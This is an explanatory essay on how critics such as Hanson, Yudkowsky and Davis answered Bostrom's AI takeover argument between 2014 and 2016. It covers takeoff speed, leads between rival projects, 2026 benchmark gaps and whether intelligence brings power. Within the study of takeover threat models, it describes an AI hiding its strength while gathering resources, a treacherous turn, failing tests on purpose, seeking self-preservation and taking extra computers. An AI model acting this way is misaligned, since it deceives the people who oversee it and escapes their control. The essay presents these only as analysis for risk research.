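# How critics received the AI takeover argument, 2014 to 2016

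## The takeover argument of 2014 and its assumptions

The AI takeover argument holds that the first machine far more intelligent than people could gain control of the world, and that what it then did would probably be disastrous for humanity. The version most critics answered is the one that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom did not say that such a machine was close. He thought it somewhat likely to arrive this century, and his preface warns that "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong." What he defended was a chain of conditional steps:

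1. Someone builds a machine with roughly human-level general intelligence.
2. Its abilities climb far past those of people, probably quickly.
3. One project makes this climb well ahead of every rival.
4. The lead is large enough to let that project, or its AI, take over the world.
5. The leader uses the advantage and becomes the single power at the top of the world order.
6. The machine's goals now decide the future, and unless its makers took great care, those goals lead to harm.

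Nearly every step in the original argument includes a "may" or a "likely". The conclusion is only that existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is "a plausible default outcome".

### Takeoff

In Bostrom's account, takeoff begins when an AI system matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools of a rich country in 2014, and ends when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to negotiate treaties and try out new safeguards. If it took months, they could use only the institutions they already had, and if it took hours, they would depend entirely on earlier preparations.

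Bostrom admitted that no change this large has ever happened at fast or moderate speed. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took at least decades. He still thought a slow takeoff improbable, partly because he thought recalcitrance, his term for how much effort it takes to improve a system further, might drop around human level. A single missing insight could hold a program back until somebody found it. Enough cheap computing power might already be available for a project to run thousands of copies at once (a "hardware overhang"). And a machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks.

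Some early readers were not convinced. In *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of this chapter by an online reading group, one participant asked why a machine that reads quickly would reach human level without having already read most of the internet. The same reasoning applies to hardware, since developers will already have bought extra computers if they are cheap and useful. Another participant suggested that weaker machines might be unable to read at all, but conceded that the sudden jump in reading ability would then need explaining. The objection has held up, since large language models took in much of the public internet during training, well before anyone called them human-level.

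### The growth relation

Bostrom's other reason for expecting speed was that the effort going into improvement would itself grow. He put effort and difficulty into one relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power means design effort weighted by its quality. It comes from the system itself, the project running it and the rest of the world. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system contributes more than everyone else combined, so each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next.

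How explosive this gets depends on recalcitrance. Write I for intelligence and t for time, and suppose the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, while recalcitrance stays at a constant k. Then

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = A·e^(t/k),

where A is the starting level. This is exponential growth, like compound interest, with a doubling every k·ln 2 units of time. It matches the solution in the book.

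Now let recalcitrance fall as 1/I while effort stays proportional to intelligence. Dividing I by 1/I gives

dI/dt = I², which gives I = I₀/(1 − I₀t),

where I₀ is the starting level. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at t = 1/I₀ the formula goes to infinity.

Bostrom's version of this case differs slightly because it includes human effort. He assumed that people apply a constant effort c, that this doubles the system's capacity I every 18 months, and that the crossover comes when I = c. After that, dI/dt = (c + I)·I. With c = ln 2/18 per month, the solution is I/(c + I) = ½·2^(t/18), where t is the number of months since the crossover. Capacity becomes infinite at exactly 18 months and first doubles at 7.5 months, both of which match the book. A thousandfold gain takes 17.97 months, where the book gives 17.9. If people stopped helping at the crossover, capacity would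 take about 26 months to become infinite. Real growth would slow before then, as the system neared physical limits.

The predicted explosion depends on the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Bostrom based this on an 18-month doubling time, roughly in line with Moore's law (the historical doubling of computing power per dollar) plus advances in software. If constant effort produces steady doubling, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. But Bostrom conceded in an endnote that investment and staff in chip development had risen, though he thought software gains might make up the difference. If effort rose in step with capability, the same steady doubling implies constant recalcitrance, and growth is only exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear.

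No one can use Bostrom's relation to predict how fast a takeoff would be without first measuring recalcitrance. Bostrom offered both scenarios "for illustration only" and claimed only that the feedback loop tends strongly to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. The computer scientist Ernest Davis later objected to equations that treat intelligence as a single quantity.

### One project ahead

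Speed matters in the argument mainly because of what it does to rivals. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. Whether any project gets one depends on how the length of the takeoff compares with the gap between the leader and the runner-up. To estimate the gap, Bostrom looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union:

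| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
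| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The figures are very approximate, but every gap is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. So in a fast takeoff, the leader would almost certainly finish before the next project began its own takeoff. In a slow one, several projects would advance at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

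Bostrom argued that even a moderate takeoff might leave a single winner. If each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, a project with a six-month head start finishes three months before the next one reaches the crossover. Any head start above three months would let the leader finish before the follower's crossover, and five of the six historical gaps were longer than that. However, the result depends on very fast progress after the crossover, driven by a feedback loop that nobody had measured. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) later defended the broader idea that one project can win without a sudden jump.

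Followers can also copy. Bostrom granted that imitation, espionage and expropriation all work against a leader. He replied that an AI's parts need have no interests of their own, so rivals would find no disgruntled employees to poach. (An endnote adds that software is also unusually easy to steal.)

### From a lead to world control

To explain how software could turn a lead into control, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. By his definition, an AI has the technology research superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization in that field, so at most one agent can have it at a time. An AI that earned several billion dollars a year would not have the economic superpower, because the rest of the world economy is about ten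 thousand times larger.

An AI can use one superpower to gain others. If it is very good at improving AI, for example, it can use that skill to acquire the other five. In Bostrom's sample scenario, programmers build an AI that can improve itself. It becomes better than them at AI design, and its abilities then grow rapidly. It hides its strength while it gathers money, computers and human helpers, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom warned readers not to fixate on the details, because he thought a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any person could.

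A leader that *can* take over might decline to. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not conquer the world. Bostrom gave reasons for such restraint. People rarely gamble everything on a chance of gaining more, many follow moral rules whatever the payoff, and they cannot foresee how a seizure of power will end. Conspirators fear betrayal by one another, and a nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm. He thought each of these restraints might be weaker or absent in a superintelligent AI, which would therefore be more likely to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom had introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), where he described such an agency as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy.

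### Why the goals might be harmful

A singleton, as Bostrom defined it, need not be bad, since it could be a world democracy as well as a tyranny. If it is an AI, the outcome depends on its final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. His argument about that outcome relied on two claims.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A superb planner could, for example, care only about calculating the digits of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect a bad goal. Bostrom's reason to expect one was that code that counts digits of pi is much easier to write than code that measures human flourishing, and a team in a hurry will install the goal it knows how to write.

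Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an AI reason to take the same intermediate steps. Bostrom's list of these steps was preserving itself, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and acquiring more resources. Even an AI calculating pi could use all the matter and energy it could reach. It could have reason to harm people, because they are made of usable matter and might try to switch it off. Bostrom qualified this for an AI with rivals of similar strength, since expansion may not benefit it and its strategy becomes more complicated. The frightening version of the claim therefore depends on the earlier steps of the argument, because it applies most clearly to an AI that is already far ahead of its competitors.

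Bostrom argued that testing an AI before release does not solve the problem, because the AI could make a "treacherous turn", behaving well while it is weak and acting against people once it is strong enough to succeed. A clever enough AI with harmful goals has the same reason as a friendly one to behave well in the laboratory, since good behaviour gets it released. It might also fail some of the harder tests on purpose to hide how capable it has become.

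### Slow takeoffs and many powers

Bostrom wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", and he gave a whole chapter to the multipolar outcome, in which several AI systems or their owners hold power and none dominates. He warned that cheap, copyable digital workers could push wages below what a person needs to live. He compared human workers to horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. People, unlike horses, own capital, which earns roughly 30 percent of world income, and its owners could become enormously rich if property rights held. A singleton might also form later, through a treaty or because organizations staffed by perfectly loyal digital workers outgrew the rest. Disproving the fast takeoff would therefore remove Bostrom's main route to a takeover, but it would not answer this chapter's arguments.

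### What the debate of 2008 had left open

Some people online already knew much of this argument. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated "foom", a local takeoff in which one small project outgrows the rest of the world in a short time. Their posts on the blog Overcoming Bias were republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change over decades, with many people building on one another's inventions as they did in the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky expected an AI that improved itself very quickly. They never settled whether self-improvement would produce gains faster than ordinary innovation does, or whether those gains would stay inside the project that made them. Near the end of the exchange, Hanson wrote a post called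 "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky wrote one called "What I Think, If Not Why". They debated again in person in June 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on the economics of an intelligence explosion in 2013. Bostrom, who knew this literature, judged that growth models of this kind were more useful for their concepts than for forecasts.

### Four assumptions under attack

In the following years, critics concentrated on four assumptions. A fast takeoff was the obvious target, because without one, or at least very rapid progress at the end, several projects would complete the takeoff at about the same time.

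Others doubted that advanced AI would be a single unified agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve goals. Bostrom's argument depended on unity as well as agency, because an AI whose parts all serve one goal can plot without the risk that one part will betray the others. He also considered AI built only as a tool, but replied that software powerful enough to replace an agent may have to search so widely for plans that it starts behaving like an agent without anyone intending it.

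The argument also assumes that intelligence converts easily into power. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", and thought one gullible human helper might be enough to get it started in the physical world. But he granted in an endnote that where design and simulation cannot replace experiments, the AI's advantage in technology would depend on its access to laboratory equipment. That is a large concession to leave in an endnote, since much technology seems to need experiments.

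The last assumption is that human institutions fail to stop the project because they notice too late or draw the wrong lesson. Bostrom did expect governments to try to nationalize any project they believed was close to takeoff. But he also imagined years in which driverless cars crashed less and military robots killed fewer bystanders as they became smarter. Officials would conclude that smarter AI is safer, and industries would grow up around it. When a laboratory then reported that its new general AI had behaved perfectly in every test, nobody with the power to stop the project would see a reason to.

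The main exchanges came in roughly this order:

- **2014:** Robin Hanson disputes that one project could outgrow the rest of the world.
- **2014–2015:** Ernest Davis questions whether more intelligence means more power. John Searle, Rodney Brooks and John Danaher take up machine motives and hidden intentions.
- **2014–2015:** Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel dissent as builders of general AI.
- **2015–2016:** Miles Brundage, Edward Geist and Maciej Ceglowski write about what human institutions would do.
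- **December 2015:** OpenAI's founders make a case for many AI systems in many hands.
- **March 2016:** AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol and starts an argument about sudden progress.
- **Late 2016:** Researchers quarrel over what AI experts believe about superintelligence.
- **2018:** Paul Christiano argues for a slow takeoff.
- **2019:** Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as a collection of bounded services.

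## Robin Hanson on why one project would not outgrow the world

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued against foom in 2008 and still did not believe in it in 2014. After *Superintelligence* came out that July, he read it and a few dozen reviews, and found only two, both on Goodreads, that mentioned his main objection. He restated the objection in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and asked readers to tell him where he was going wrong.

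Hanson expected machines to eventually become better than people at nearly all mental work. He also accepted that smarter machines might make the whole economy grow much faster, and that the gains might be uneven. He mainly disputed the idea of a "local explosion", in which one project leaves all its rivals behind. He found it implausible that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would build a single machine that, within weeks, went from losing to an ordinary person with ordinary tools to taking over the world.

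### Thousands of modules

Much of Hanson's disagreement with Bostrom is already present in their definitions of intelligence. Hanson defined it as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them, so a machine could become much more intelligent only by getting better at a great many things. Bostrom defined it as skill at prediction and planning, which sounds more like one ability that somebody could find and improve.

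Hanson argued that each task uses many modules, or specialized parts that each do one job. Evolution filled the human brain with good modules, and programmers have spent seventy years building libraries of software ones. One objection is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which seems to point to a single general ability. Hanson replied that shared modules would produce the same pattern. If two tasks use 100 modules each and share 50, and people's modules vary independently and matter equally, scores on the two tasks will correlate at 0.5 even without a general ability.

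With so many modules, improving any one achieves little. If a system's output is the sum of equal contributions from 1,000 modules, making one module ten times better raises the total by 0.9 percent. Hanson thought a machine that could innovate across a wide range of fields would need much better versions of thousands of modules. Bostrom had drawn comparisons with the projects that built nuclear weapons and rockets, but Hanson did not see how a project of that size could produce all those improved modules.

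He also said that most gains in software are small. Programs tend to break outside the setting their authors had in mind, so most innovation consists of writing new modules that resemble old ones but work in a slightly different setting. Most gains also spread, because a team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project, and the buyers build on the improvement in their own projects.

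Hanson doubted that a better overall design would put one project far ahead. In his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended around 1994, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He thought big systems succeeded mostly by getting a lot of details right. He also thought most software progress came from cheaper hardware, which made it possible to run good ideas that people already had. Anyone can buy cheaper hardware, so it gives no single project much of an edge. The claim about architecture has the thinnest support of any in the review, since it rests largely on his memory of the field before deep learning.

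Hanson illustrated how odd he found the idea of a local explosion by imagining someone in the year 1000 who knew that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful and that it involved iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, stands in the city square waving it about, and commands everyone to bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to run it. Hanson thought the same would be true of superintelligence. The analogy explains his view very well but is not evidence for it, because it assumes that intelligence resembles industry.

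Hanson's sense of timing has held up badly. He wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries", and that people still produced most of the value in innovation. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' labour for each human workday. But the case against a local explosion does not depend on when machines catch up with people.

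### Twenty doublings in ten weeks

If the project started with a millionth of the world's capacity to innovate, it would have to grow more than 1,500 times as fast as the world economy to match the world in ten weeks. Two to the twentieth power is slightly more than a million, so the project would need about 20 doublings, or one every 3.5 days. Hanson gave the doubling time of the world economy as fifteen years, or about 5,500 days.

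Even a project that started with a thousandth of world capacity would need 10 doublings, or one a week, which is still almost 800 times the world's rate. Hanson summarized Bostrom's premise as a takeover "within a few weeks", although Bostrom had also counted takeoffs lasting months or years among the likely ones. Over a full year, a project that started at a millionth would have to double every 18 days, about 300 times as fast as the economy. Hanson's question therefore applies to the milder version of the claim too, though he was describing the most extreme one.

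High speed alone was not what he objected to. His point was that whatever speeds up the project will probably speed up its rivals as well. Suppose the project doubles every 3.5 days and outsiders, by buying, copying or rediscovering its methods, manage some fraction of that growth rate:

| Outsiders' growth rate, as a share of the project's | Time for the project to match the world |
|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks |
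| 50 percent | 20 weeks |
| 90 percent | 100 weeks |
| 99 percent | 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years |

In the 90 percent case, the outside world would double 180 times before the project caught up. No physical economy could double that many times, so growth would hit its limits while the project was still far behind. The project could try to keep its methods secret, but Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that a project that isolates itself also gives up the revenue it needs to grow.

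In a November 2014 note, Hanson added that Bostrom "simply" gave no argument for expecting foom and assumed that his readers already found it likely enough to be worth studying. This criticism is too harsh about speed, for which Bostrom gave several reasons, but fairer about his treatment of the rest of the world. His chart of a takeoff holds humanity's combined ability flat at its present level, which leaves out anything people outside the project learn during the takeoff. He also estimated the gap between rivals from weapons and space programs, which kept their discoveries secret and did not sell them, whereas software companies mostly sell theirs.

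### The exception for brain emulations

Hanson did allow that brain emulation could produce a sudden gain. An emulation, or "em", is a copy of a particular human brain, scanned in enough detail to run as software. An em that almost works is not very useful, so a project could gain a great deal at once when it got one working. The em would have all its thousands of modules from the start because evolution had already made them. Hanson described this as moving intelligence from people to machines instead of creating it, and he set it aside in the review to concentrate on ordinary software.

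Large language models fit neither case neatly. Developers train them on human writing, which transfers a lot of what people know into a machine without anyone writing the modules by hand. But companies were already selling half-working versions, so the sharp step from useless to valuable that the exception depends on did not occur.

### Yudkowsky's answer

When Hanson asked his question, Yudkowsky had already published the most detailed reply to it. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) revisited the 2008 debate and tried to state exactly what the two sides disagreed about. He introduced the subject with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The matching quantity for an AI is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. If k is below 1, progress fizzles out, and if k is slightly above 1, it grows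 steadily, as the world economy does. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this second view to Hanson, but added that Hanson had not confirmed it. If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, progress explodes.

The delay before neutrons are released matters as much as k. In the first man-made pile, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because the reaction depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that come out late. With the same k and no delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky meant the pile as an illustration and said he was not arguing by analogy. He argued that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to get bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains directly to improve its own code and hardware.

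If he is right, this undermines Hanson's premise that a project cannot improve much faster than the world does. It doesn't explain why only one project would benefit, since other AIs could reinvest as well. Yudkowsky devoted a section to this gap, asking why the country that knows most doesn't pull further and further ahead if knowledge produces more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8 percent a year and Australia at about 3 percent, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Early humans, by contrast, did pull further ahead of chimpanzees, whose gene pool never received the human improvements.

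Whether one project could outgrow the world therefore depends largely on whether AI projects share innovations, as countries do, or develop separately, as species do. Yudkowsky described both extremes. In the local extreme, the few leading projects publish little, either to protect a profitable method, as hedge funds do, or because they think publishing is dangerous, as the physicist Leo Szilard did when he held back the idea of a fission chain reaction. Their AIs also differ so much internally that it is easier for one to relearn a lesson from raw data than to import it from another. In the global extreme, many projects with similar designs trade improvements freely, because each earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to itself, just as Stephen King does better by selling a novel than by keeping it private.

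Secrecy and incompatible designs both go against Hanson's premise that gains spread. His answer about lost revenue is a good one for a company that expects to be in business for years. Yudkowsky replied that it fails if the returns are high enough. If some trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars. He said he did not find so extreme a case plausible, but used it to show that with large enough returns, one project wins almost regardless of everything else.

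Yudkowsky also suggested that a seven-day lead could grow into a technological gap wide enough for the leader to shut down its competitors. Whether it does depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, seven days apart. If both double in capability every 3.5 days, the leader is always four times as capable as the follower. But if the difficulty of improvement falls as intelligence rises, so that growth follows the equation dI/dt = I² from Bostrom's explosive case, the ratio between them grows. The leader is 1.1 times as capable seventy days before the formula reaches infinity, twice as capable with seven days left, 8 times with one day left, and 169 times with one hour left. A growing lead therefore depends on the same unmeasured assumption about falling difficulty as the explosion itself.

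Yudkowsky thought an AI could start an explosion by being very good at building AI, even while it was still poor at other tasks, such as manipulating people. It would then not need to excel at the average mental task, at least at first. Hanson would say that building AI itself takes hundreds of skills, and neither of them had a way to measure how many. Yudkowsky also mentioned that an AI might buy or steal access to far more computers. If it got a hundred times more hardware and could make full use of it, it would cover between six and seven of the twenty doublings without inventing anything.

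He used the comparison with other primates as evidence against the idea that intelligence improves only through a vast number of small changes. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so a fairly small addition seems to have produced the difference in power. In the 2014 review, Hanson agreed that the human modules are not very different, but thought they differed just enough to let people pass innovations on to one another through culture. On this account, humans won because they shared discoveries widely among themselves, which is closer to Hanson's picture of innovation than to a lone genius machine. But it is still awkward for him, because humans did not share those discoveries with other species.

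Yudkowsky argued that people might be left out even if AIs traded improvements freely among themselves, because people cannot install a new algorithm in their brains. He compared humanity in that case to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Even if Hanson was right that no single project would outgrow the others, people might still lose control to an economy of machines.

Yudkowsky still expected the local version, mainly because he expected large returns on self-improvement. But he made a concession on Hanson's central point. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared methods, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, had shifted him "significantly" towards finding the global version "not completely unthinkable".

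### Copying, trade and a fast learner

In April 2016 Hanson discussed the same questions with Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a funder that was looking into the risks of advanced AI. The notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), contain perhaps the best short objection to his argument about modules. The funder thought it possible that a few more advances, each about as important as recent ones in deep learning, would be enough to reach human-level AI. These advances might produce a system that learned very quickly how to improve itself in many areas, though the funder did not expect them to make a machine good at everything directly. However complicated the finished AI was, a few learning algorithms would have produced that complexity.

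A tenfold improvement in one of a thousand modules adds 0.9 percent only if that module does one job among many. That calculation doesn't apply if the module's job is to build and improve the other 999. Hanson appealed to experience in reply, saying that complex systems such as brains, ecosystems, economies and large programs usually improve through many small changes. He thought the past half-century of software should be the benchmark unless someone gave a specific reason to expect AI to be different. He also suspected that young AI researchers tend to believe their field's problems are nearly solved.

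Hanson also drew a comparison with companies such as Google, whose advances in software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy, because an innovation in one industry rarely helps in all the others. He thought intelligence was fragmented in much the same way.

Hanson argued that in prehistory, the first group with an innovation sometimes won outright because others could neither copy it nor trade for its benefits. He explained early humans' victory over other species this way. Since then, he argued, innovators have usually gained a significant but not decisive advantage, as with farming and industry. He credited the Industrial Revolution more to better communication among experts, for instance through scientific societies, than to any one invention such as the steam engine. Europeans were better than others at producing new knowledge during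 this period, but other societies were still ahead in some fields and Europe needed to trade with them, so its innovations spread. He concluded that an AI could take over only if it needed nobody else's cooperation in any area, which he considered unlikely.

The European example is weaker than Hanson made it sound. European states conquered a large part of the world in those centuries, and their trading partners often had little say. It made little difference to the people they conquered that there were several powers rather than one. The example does support him on a narrower point, since Britain industrialized first and its neighbours caught up before it could dominate them.

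Hanson has since put the chance of foom at much less than one percent. He reasoned that it needs an advance that is sudden, broadly useful and secret for a long time, and that each of these is rare. Multiplying their probabilities gives a very small chance of all three, but this is valid only if they are independent. The fast learner that Open Philanthropy had in mind would be sudden and broadly useful for the same reason, so those two properties would not be independent.

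### An ally and a grant

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason University, sided with Hanson in March 2016. Yudkowsky had asked him which of four statements he denied. Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice, and he accepted instrumental convergence. He rejected rapid gains in capability, writing that he thought Hanson had won the foom debate and that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years. He offered no new argument against rapid gains. More usefully, he complained that Yudkowsky had spoken only of their "possibility" instead of giving a probability and a time frame.

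Yudkowsky replied in the first comment that he agreed about probabilities. He would not name a year for AGI, but he said he would be "pretty shocked" if an AI passed an unrestricted test of every human ability that an hour's conversation can reveal and life was still going on as usual two years later.

Three months later Open Philanthropy gave Hanson $264,525 over three years to develop his view, and a supplement in July 2017 brought the grant to $277,435. Hanson planned to collect models of what software costs and how productive its makers are, describe near-human AI in the same terms, and work out the social consequences. His proposal, which accompanies George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, assumed that AI would come from a steady accumulation of software tools and that no single actor would dominate. The project could therefore explore what such a world would be like, but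 not whether it was likely. Open Philanthropy wrote in *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* that the scenario was not necessarily the most likely one. Its main worry was that advanced AI might turn out to be very different from other software.

### How far ahead the leader is in 2026

There are now figures for how long an AI model can keep the lead. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year from March 2023, and that no later model had kept it for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. A company can stay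 ahead for longer than any one of its models, because it can replace its own top model with a newer one. Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.9 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 in April. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro's score.

The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that the two companies were level by late November, at about 174 each on the same index. Ordinary users can hardly tell the leaders apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes ratings from March 2026 based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic, in first place, was 22 points ahead of OpenAI, in fourth, so voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53 times in 100.

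Followers further back are months behind, not years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a proprietary model first reached the score of the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI has made similar comparisons, including one for cybersecurity that Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarized:

| Follower and leader | Gap | Source |
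|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model and proprietary models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best US open-weight model and proprietary models, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

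These figures seem to support Hanson's premise that gains spread. Companies guard their methods much more closely than the academic researchers of his youth did, but their rivals still catch up within months.

His premise about modules looks weaker. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), one general-purpose model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in tests of scientific research workflows, building 3D scenes and robotics, and second in physics reasoning and factual knowledge. A single model that can do all of this is much closer to the general learner that Open Philanthropy described than to a library of hand-made parts. The leading model still varies by task. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 stayed ahead in software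 engineering, 167 to 164.

The leading projects are also no longer tiny. Parekh put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion, a little under a thousandth of world output. If revenue is used as a crude measure of capacity, such a company is between ten and eleven doublings from matching the world, instead of twenty.

As with the Cold War races, whether a lead of seven weeks matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. We can't tell from the gaps of 2026 whether it would matter, because they predate the start of Bostrom's takeoff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for its employees.

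Public scores also leave out whatever a company has not released. Raschka pointed out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders could not use it. Liberty quotes him as saying it raised productivity enough to bring some plans forward by six months. By November OpenAI had a stronger, unreleased model. Parekh compared the two on the company's measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. He read GPT-6.2 Astra at about 0.76 and the unreleased model at about 0.73.

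## Ernest Davis on whether more intelligence means more power

Hanson accepted that machines would become far more intelligent than people, and argued about who would get the benefit. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked how much the extra intelligence would achieve. He wrote his short review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), in October 2014, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it the following March. Davis thought the opening chapters of Bostrom's book were the best survey he had seen of how superhuman intelligence might come about. He objected to four assumptions in the rest:

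- Intelligence is a single quantity with practically no upper limit.
- A large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power.
- A very intelligent machine would be nearly omnipotent.
- It is much harder to give a machine ethics than to give it intelligence.

Rob Bensinger replied in February 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, he called the review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's core assumptions, but said Davis had overstated Bostrom's claims. Bostrom never wrote that intelligence could be infinite, that it made anything omnipotent, or that building an intelligent machine was easy.

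That is true of Bostrom's wording, but Davis had anticipated part of the complaint. He said in a footnote that by "infinite" he meant limited only by things like the size of the universe. He also predicted that Bostrom would call the single scale a simplification, but he argued that Bostrom's case is much weaker without it.

### One number or many

Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, had said that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse. Davis agreed, but denied that this meant AI would cross the smaller gap sooner. He argued that because there have been very few Einsteins, we know less about what made them exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares.

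Bensinger replied that the argument did not need a single scale of intelligence. Bostrom had suggested in a note that one could instead describe a mind's abilities in many dimensions, and had said that even if an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. Bensinger preferred the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build still better programmers. On this argument, other reasoning abilities will also rise sharply if they tend to improve along with programming ability.

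This version is more believable, but it makes the speed of self-improvement harder to estimate. Suppose self-improvement depends equally on programming skill P and research judgement J, with the effort going into it proportional to √(PJ), and its difficulty stays constant. If both abilities rise together, growth is exponential, as it was with one number. If judgement stalls, dP/dt is proportional to √P, and programming skill grows only as the square of time. So Davis was right that the simplification matters. Bensinger more or less allowed for this, since his list of open questions included whether self-improvement would repeatedly stall and whether other abilities would lag far behind.

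An independent response, *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, also concluded that Bostrom should have considered models with several dimensions. It still predicted a fast takeoff unless every ability that feeds self-improvement hit an obstacle. In the example above, however, exponential growth ends if just one ability stalls, because the other cannot fully make up for it.

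### Elephants and mice

Bostrom traced human dominance to a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain. Davis pointed out that a much larger increase had come earlier, before there were any humans, and had produced no such jump in power. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be as far above people as people are above mice. Davis asked what would happen if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse. (Maciej Ceglowski also argued from animals in 2016.)

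An elephant's brain weighs roughly ten thousand times as much as a mouse's, but elephants do not rule over mice. A human brain weighs only about three times as much as a chimpanzee's, yet people could wipe out chimpanzees if they chose to. Brain size is therefore a poor guide to power. This is a good argument against inferring power from hardware alone, but it doesn't show whether an AI's gain would be like the elephant's over the mouse or the human's over the chimpanzee.

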